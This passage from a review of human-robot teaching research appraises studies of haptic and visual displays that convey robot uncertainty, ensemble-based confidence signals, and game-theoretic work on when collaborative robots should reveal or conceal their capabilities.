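Two systems from other groups are relevant to the choice of channels, although both show the robot's physical situation or perception rather than what it has learned from a teacher. *SPIRIT* (Lee, Balachandran and colleagues, 2026) lets operators remotely control a robot arm on a suspended platform. A headset displays how confident the robot is about a valve's position, and a force-feedback device lets the operator feel the robot's assistance. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, the assistance switches off and the operator has full control.

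In a study with 15 people, everyone grasped the valve with this system during a simulated perception failure, compared with 40 percent when the faulty assistance stayed on. Participants rated both the headset and the force feedback as helpful for understanding the robot's confidence (6.8 and 6.3 on an eight-point scale). But besides showing people the robot's confidence, the system switched off the harmful assistance, which could explain most of the difference in success.

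In *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test wristbands that squeeze and vibrate. People performed best when a squeeze confirmed success, such as a stable grip, and a vibration warned of a problem. Mullen and colleagues had used both sensations only to ask for help. In one-handed tasks, the wristbands worked about as well as visual feedback. They worked better than visual feedback when people controlled two grippers and could not watch both, which matches the finding from the game that touch is most useful when people need their eyes for something else.

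### Displays wrapped around the robot arm

In kinesthetic teaching the person already has their hands on the robot, so the arm itself can communicate with them by touch. Losey's lab developed this idea with Laura Blumenschein's soft robotics group at Purdue University. In *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021), Alvarez Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues made an inflatable sleeve from plastic tubes sealed into a grid of small squares to keep it flexible and give it a texture. The sleeve inflates as the robot becomes less certain, with pressure rising in proportion from 1 psi (pounds per square inch) at 0 percent uncertainty to 3 psi at 100 percent.

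The researchers first tested how small a pressure difference people can feel. Ten participants touched the display at two pressures, one of them always 2 psi, and said which was higher. The smallest difference they could detect 75 percent of the time averaged 11.4 percent of the reference pressure, a ratio called the Weber fraction. Individual values ranged from 5 to 22 percent. On the robot's scale, a typical person could notice when an uncertainty of 50 percent rose by about 11 percentage points.

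These figures come from a stationary display that people could touch for as long as they liked. In a follow-up with nine usable participants, the average Weber fraction was 15.5 percent and each comparison took about 25 seconds. Someone guiding a moving arm probably perceives less detail, but for many purposes they only need to tell a firm sleeve from a soft one.

The main study compared the wrapped sleeve with the same kind of inflatable display lying on the table and with a screen that showed uncertainty as a percentage. Ten people taught a robot arm three tidying tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a ball in a basket. The researchers had already trained the robot on expert demonstrations that left out either the beginning or the end of each task. Participants guided the arm through the whole task once, tried to identify where the robot was uncertain, and then demonstrated only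 that part.

The second demonstration took less time with the wrapped display than with either alternative and reduced the robot's uncertainty more (p < .05). It also matched the missing part better than with the display on the table, but the difference from the screen was not significant (p = .287). People seem to have learned where the robot needed help about as well from a number on a screen as from the pressure under their hands.

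Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues were surprised that the demonstrations nevertheless improved the robot more. They attribute this to people using the screen, who kept pausing their demonstrations to look at it. If so, the advantage came from leaving the teacher's movement undisturbed, not from a better understanding of the robot. The measure of improvement is also limited, because it records how much more confident the robot became and not how well it would then perform the task.

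Participants' expectations may also have affected the results. Some assumed a robot would always know how a task begins, and one asked, "How can a robot be confused at the beginning?" A person who thinks this way may dismiss a correct signal, whatever device delivers it.

### One signal or several

A single pressure can show that the robot is uncertain but not what it is uncertain about. Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022), in *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, therefore built narrower inflatable rings that could carry three signals. They compared two layouts. One put a different signal at the base, the middle and the end of the arm. The other put all three signals side by side at each of those places, so that people could feel all of them wherever they held the arm.

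Ten people only had to say which of three signals had the highest pressure. They were more accurate when the signals were spread out, with 96 percent correct answers against 93 percent, but they took 15 seconds instead of 12 because they had to reach farther.

That ranking reversed when people taught the robot. Twelve participants guided an arm through a mock welding task in which the robot needed help at different moments with its height, orientation or distance from the table's edge. Their demonstrations improved more with the gathered signals than with the spread ones (p < .01). The spread layout had forced them to let go of the arm and feel for signals elsewhere. Eight participants liked the gathered layout best, and the other four preferred a screen. The gathered signals did not lead to better demonstrations than the screen (p = .769), but people finished sooner with them because they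 spent less time stopping to look and think.

The two groups later asked whether the best signal differs from person to person. *A Modular Haptic Display with Reconfigurable Signals for Personalized Information Transfer* (Alvarez Valdivia, Christie and colleagues, 2025) describes inflatable finger rings that can vary in pressure, pulse rate or area of contact with the skin. People can switch between these signals by reconnecting air tubes. An algorithm recommends a pair of signals by estimating how much information each pair would convey. The estimate depends on how many distinct levels the pair offers and which signals the person says they prefer. A pair with many levels scores poorly if the person is likely to confuse those levels.

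Thirteen people used the rings to find targets that only the robot knew. In both tasks, they made smaller errors with the recommended pair than with the lowest-ranked one, and they did not take significantly longer. The algorithm recommended pressure and contact area to nine of them, so the average gain may partly reflect that this pair was clearer for most people. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues report that the other four, who received different recommendations, also performed best with the pair recommended to them.

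## Whether reporting back helps, and when it may not

Most of the lab's studies of displays and wristbands compared one device with another. The chair-assembly study in the 2023 review by Habibian and colleagues also included a condition without a device, in which people could rely only on the robot's behavior.

Twelve people taught a robot arm to pick up wooden legs and insert them into the base of a chair. The robot had started with too few expert demonstrations to cover the whole task. The participants watched it work and could stop it at any time to guide it to the correct waypoint, a position the arm should reach during the task. The robot added each correction to its examples and retrained.

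Everyone taught the robot under three conditions. In one, the robot gave only implicit feedback. In another, a screen beside the robot marked the learned waypoints with colored spheres, green where the robot was confident and red where it was not. In the third, an augmented reality headset showed the waypoints in the workspace, and a wristband squeezed when the arm approached a waypoint the robot was unsure about.

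### How disagreement becomes a warning

The robot's policy, the rule that turns a situation into an action, was a neural network. Such a network outputs a waypoint whether or not its training covered anything similar, so a single output doesn't show how uncertain the network is. To produce the explicit signals, Habibian and colleagues trained an ensemble, which is several networks that learn from the same examples but start from different random weights. The networks tend to agree where the examples determine the answer, while their different starting weights lead them to different answers elsewhere. The robot uses the average of their outputs as its next waypoint and labels itself "confused" if the standard deviation exceeds 0.45.

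Suppose five networks each propose an angle for one of the arm's joints. If they propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the standard deviation is about 0.06 and the sphere is green. If they propose 0.2, 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.8, the standard deviation is about 0.63 and the sphere is red. The average is 1.0 in both cases, so the arm's motion would not reveal the difference.

The signal measures agreement among the networks, not accuracy. If a person makes the same mistake in every correction, all the networks can learn it and the sphere will turn green.

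### Better teaching, but no single best interface

About 35 percent of the time, people who saw only the robot's behavior misread which part of the task it was attempting. One person saw the arm reach for the leftmost leg and "corrected" it by moving it to the rightmost one. Nobody made this mistake with either kind of explicit feedback. The robot also learned to reach and place the legs more accurately with explicit feedback, and its error was lowest with the headset and wristband (p < .001 compared with the screen).

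This is direct evidence that explicit feedback improves teaching, though it doesn't show which part of the feedback was responsible. The spheres showed both where the arm was heading and how certain the robot was, and the first alone may have stopped people from misreading the robot. A condition with uncolored waypoints would have separated the two effects. The review also describes a single network for the behavior-only robot and an ensemble for the others. If the robots acted on those different models, averaging several networks could account for some of the difference in error.

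People liked the screen most, even though the headset and wristband led to the lowest error. Some complained that the screen drew their eyes away from the robot, but several found the headset heavy and uncomfortable. In their 2025 study of inflatable finger rings, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues also found that people did not always prefer the signals the algorithm recommended, so preference is a poor guide to which interface works best.

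Compared with the behavior-only condition, trust rose significantly with the screen but not with the headset and wristband. The clearest gain in trust therefore did not come from the condition that produced the most accurate robot. In the questionnaire, people reported whether they could trust the robot to do the task correctly, but the analysis did not compare each person's answer with how well their robot performed.

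The study could not settle whether people adapted to the robot, another benefit that Losey expects. Answers to its two questions about adaptation were inconsistent (reliability was 0.64, below the usual threshold of 0.7), and the scores did not differ between conditions.

### Teachers' expectations

A larger study from outside Losey's lab also found that feedback helps. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle with tokens of different colors, shapes and sizes. Teachers chose three tokens as an example and wrote down what they meant to teach. A language model matched this intention to a list of concepts, and the system gave feedback based on how well the intention agreed with what the robot had learned. This feedback worked significantly better than either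 feedback on performance or no feedback.

The result suggests that teachers benefit from learning where their idea of the lesson went wrong, which a report on performance alone may not show. However, the printed formula for the mismatch score behind the feedback misses cases in which a teacher wrongly believes the robot has learned something. The formula is one minus the share of learned concepts that the teacher intended. In one example, the teacher wants to convey "different shapes and colors", but the tokens include two circles, so the robot learns only that the colors differ. The formula gives a mismatch of 0 because the one concept learned was intended. Richter and colleagues list the mismatch as 0.5, which would fit one minus the share of intended concepts that the robot learned.

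People teaching a robot can also think it is learning when it isn't. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) argue that people expect a robot to change during a lesson, as a human pupil would, while many robots update only afterwards. They propose a scale with four main levels: the robot never learns from the interaction, learns once at the end, learns at intervals or learns continuously. They placed 20 earlier papers on the scale twice, once by how often the robot updated and once by how often it would have appeared to update.

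Some of the robots never learned from their teachers, but scripted movements or gaze made them look responsive. People exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing for these robots, although this could not improve the robots' later behavior. A change in how people teach therefore does not prove that a signal is truthful. A misleading impression can even help the robot learn. In one study, a robot that learned only once, after all the demonstrations, changed position between them, which made it appear to be learning as it went. People then gave more varied demonstrations, and the robot performed better.

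Dallas and colleagues recommend tying feedback closely to what the robot has learned. Losey's displays do this by computing their signals from the robot's belief or from its ensemble. Dallas and colleagues' analysis is preliminary because it draws on one reference list and uses each study's design to infer what teachers perceived.

### When an opaque robot does better

In these studies, a person teaches a robot. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, instead consider a robot that works beside a person on a joint task. They conclude that the robot's actions sometimes should not reveal what it can do, even though the robot and the person have exactly the same goal.

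Both partners know the shared reward, but the person doesn't know the robot's type. A capable robot might be able to reach every block on a table, while a limited one, which the paper calls "confused", can reach only the nearby blocks. The person starts with a probability for each type and revises it as the robot acts. A transparent robot chooses actions that reveal its type. An opaque robot leaves the person with the same belief whichever type it is. The paper calls a robot fully opaque if this holds whatever the person does, and rationally opaque if it holds when the person acts optimally.

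Sagheb and colleagues treat the interaction as a game and find the best behavior with this equation:

V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σ b(i) · V(s_i, b_i)

Here, s is the state of the task, b is the person's belief, and r(s) is the immediate reward. The probability that the robot is type i is b(i), and s_i and b_i are the state and belief that would follow if the robot were that type. This is a form of the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the best expected value of what comes next.

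The calculation chooses the plan with the highest expected value, where a plan assigns one action to the person and one to each type of robot. Because the partners share a reward, this plan is always a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one could expect to do better by changing only their own action, given what they believe. The calculation weighs the drawbacks of a revealing action against its benefits because each future situation includes the person's belief.

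The simplest case in the paper is set on a line from 0 to 2. The team earns a reward of 1 if it ends at the near block, at 0, and a reward of 2 if it ends at the far block, at 2. It starts at 0.6 and has five steps. At each step the person can stay still or move the team by 0.2 in either direction. A capable robot adds 0.1 in either direction, but a limited one can only move 0.1 toward the near block. The person believes there is a 20 percent chance that the robot is capable. The best policy for a capable robot is then to head for the near block, just as a limited one would.

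The team could reach the far block with a capable robot, but only if both partners headed there from the first step. Suppose they try this, and each of the robot's moves shifts the person's belief by 20 percentage points. After one step, the team is at 0.9 and the person thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the robot is capable. The person therefore expects a reward of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from continuing, because with a limited robot the team could not reach the far block and would be too late to return to the near one. Turning back now still guarantees a reward of 1, so the team turns back and has gained nothing from the revealing move.

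Revealing the robot's type would help if the person recognized it immediately. The team would continue to the far block if the robot was capable and turn back in time for the near block if it was not. The expected reward would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 1 for the opaque policy.

In simulations on this line and with a robot arm, opaque behavior was optimal from more starting points when the interaction was shorter or the simulated person learned more slowly. In very short interactions, it could be optimal even with an ideal learner.

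### Higher scores with less understanding

Sagheb and colleagues then tested real people in short tasks where the theory favored an opaque robot, comparing it with a transparent robot that received a bonus for revealing actions. In an online study, 30 people shared control of a simulated car for three steps at a time. Participants earned more overall with the opaque partner (p < .05) but did not clearly prefer either one (p = .29). The analysis treated 180 pairs of scores from the 30 people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

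Another 13 people built towers with a robot arm. They identified the robot's type correctly 75 percent of the time when it was transparent and 48 percent of the time when it was opaque, which is about the rate expected from guessing. They nevertheless earned more task reward with the opaque robot (p < .001), and again had no clear preference between the two (p = .63).

The scoring helps explain why. The team gained 0.5 points when both partners picked the same block and lost 0.5 when they didn't, while each taller block added only 0.1. If picks of the same size count as the same block, a team that always picks small blocks scores 1.5 over three rounds, which make a tower of six blocks. If a capable robot instead reveals its type by picking a tall block while the person picks a small one, the team loses 0.4 points in the first round. Even if both then pick tall blocks, the total is only 1.0.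 With these scores, revealing the robot's type would raise the total only in games of six rounds or more.

### How far this conflicts with two-way feedback

The opaque robot had a fixed type and nothing to learn from its partner. A person who discovered that it was limited could work around the limitation but not remove it. A teacher who discovers that a robot is unsure about something can teach it more about that, so understanding the robot has a value that the game leaves out. Teaching also tends to take many rounds, and even under the theory, the case for transparency is stronger in longer interactions.

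Revealing information has a drawback in the game because the robot can communicate only through its actions. If a display showed the person the robot's type before the first step on the line, the team could expect 1.2 instead of 1. In the tower game, where both types were equally common, it could expect 1.8 instead of 1.5. A separate signal that took little effort would therefore help even in the cases chosen to favor opacity, but a headset or display takes time and attention, which the game does not count.

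The conflict is more serious for Losey's revealing questions, in which the robot does communicate through the trajectories it chooses and sometimes learns less from the answer as a result. If a session allows only two or three questions, or the person infers little from them, the designer has good reason to give less weight to revealing what the robot knows.

Sagheb and colleagues recommend transparent behavior when people and robots will work together for a long time, and consider opaque behavior more suitable for brief tasks or for people who learn little from the robot's actions. They study cases in which a robot withholds information because doing so maximizes the shared reward, and don't aim to encourage deception. Their user studies included only two types of robot, and they want to test more.

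### Trust outside teaching

Most of the 31 papers from 2025 and 2026 in Virginia Tech's *Publications* are about how robots learn or carry out tasks. Two that address transparency include evidence on trust or acceptance, but neither involves a person teaching a robot.

In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025), Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues built a robot that shows its planned cut on a screen, where a worker can approve or change it. After cutting, the robot estimates its uncertainty from how far the meat has moved, because a knife that hits bone tends to drag the meat along. The uncertainty was 12 percent when the meat moved 1.1 centimeters and 93 percent when it moved 4.5 centimeters. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, a red light signals the worker to come over.

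Twenty experts in robotics or meat processing watched demonstrations and rated the version that showed its plan safer, more useful and less in need of monitoring than the one that hid it. But when they ranked the two versions directly, the average ranks were similar. The experts also saw that workers could edit the plan, so their ratings don't isolate the effect of transparency.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), which Losey co-wrote, examines a case where the robot and the person want different things. Thirty people drove a simulated car while an autonomous car repeatedly tried to merge into their lane, 20 times under each of three controllers. One controller was transparent and signaled that it would yield, one was deliberately unpredictable, and one switched between the two. Median trust on a 7-point scale was 5 for the transparent controller,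 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the one that switched.

Drivers also yielded less to the transparent car as the encounters went on. The switching car got them to yield about as well as the unpredictable one did (p = .811). When a person and a robot share a goal, repeated encounters favor transparency because the person has time to use what they learn, but these drivers used what they learned to take advantage of the car.

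In simulation, a transparent car that drove assertively did no better than one that yielded, so Mun and colleagues attribute drivers' exploitation of the transparent car to its predictability. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive whenever their uncertainty stayed low, so much of that result was built into the simulation. In the study with real drivers, the transparent car was also the one that yielded. To measure trust, the researchers asked participants whether the car behaved safely, so participants may have been rating its caution more than how easy it was to understand.
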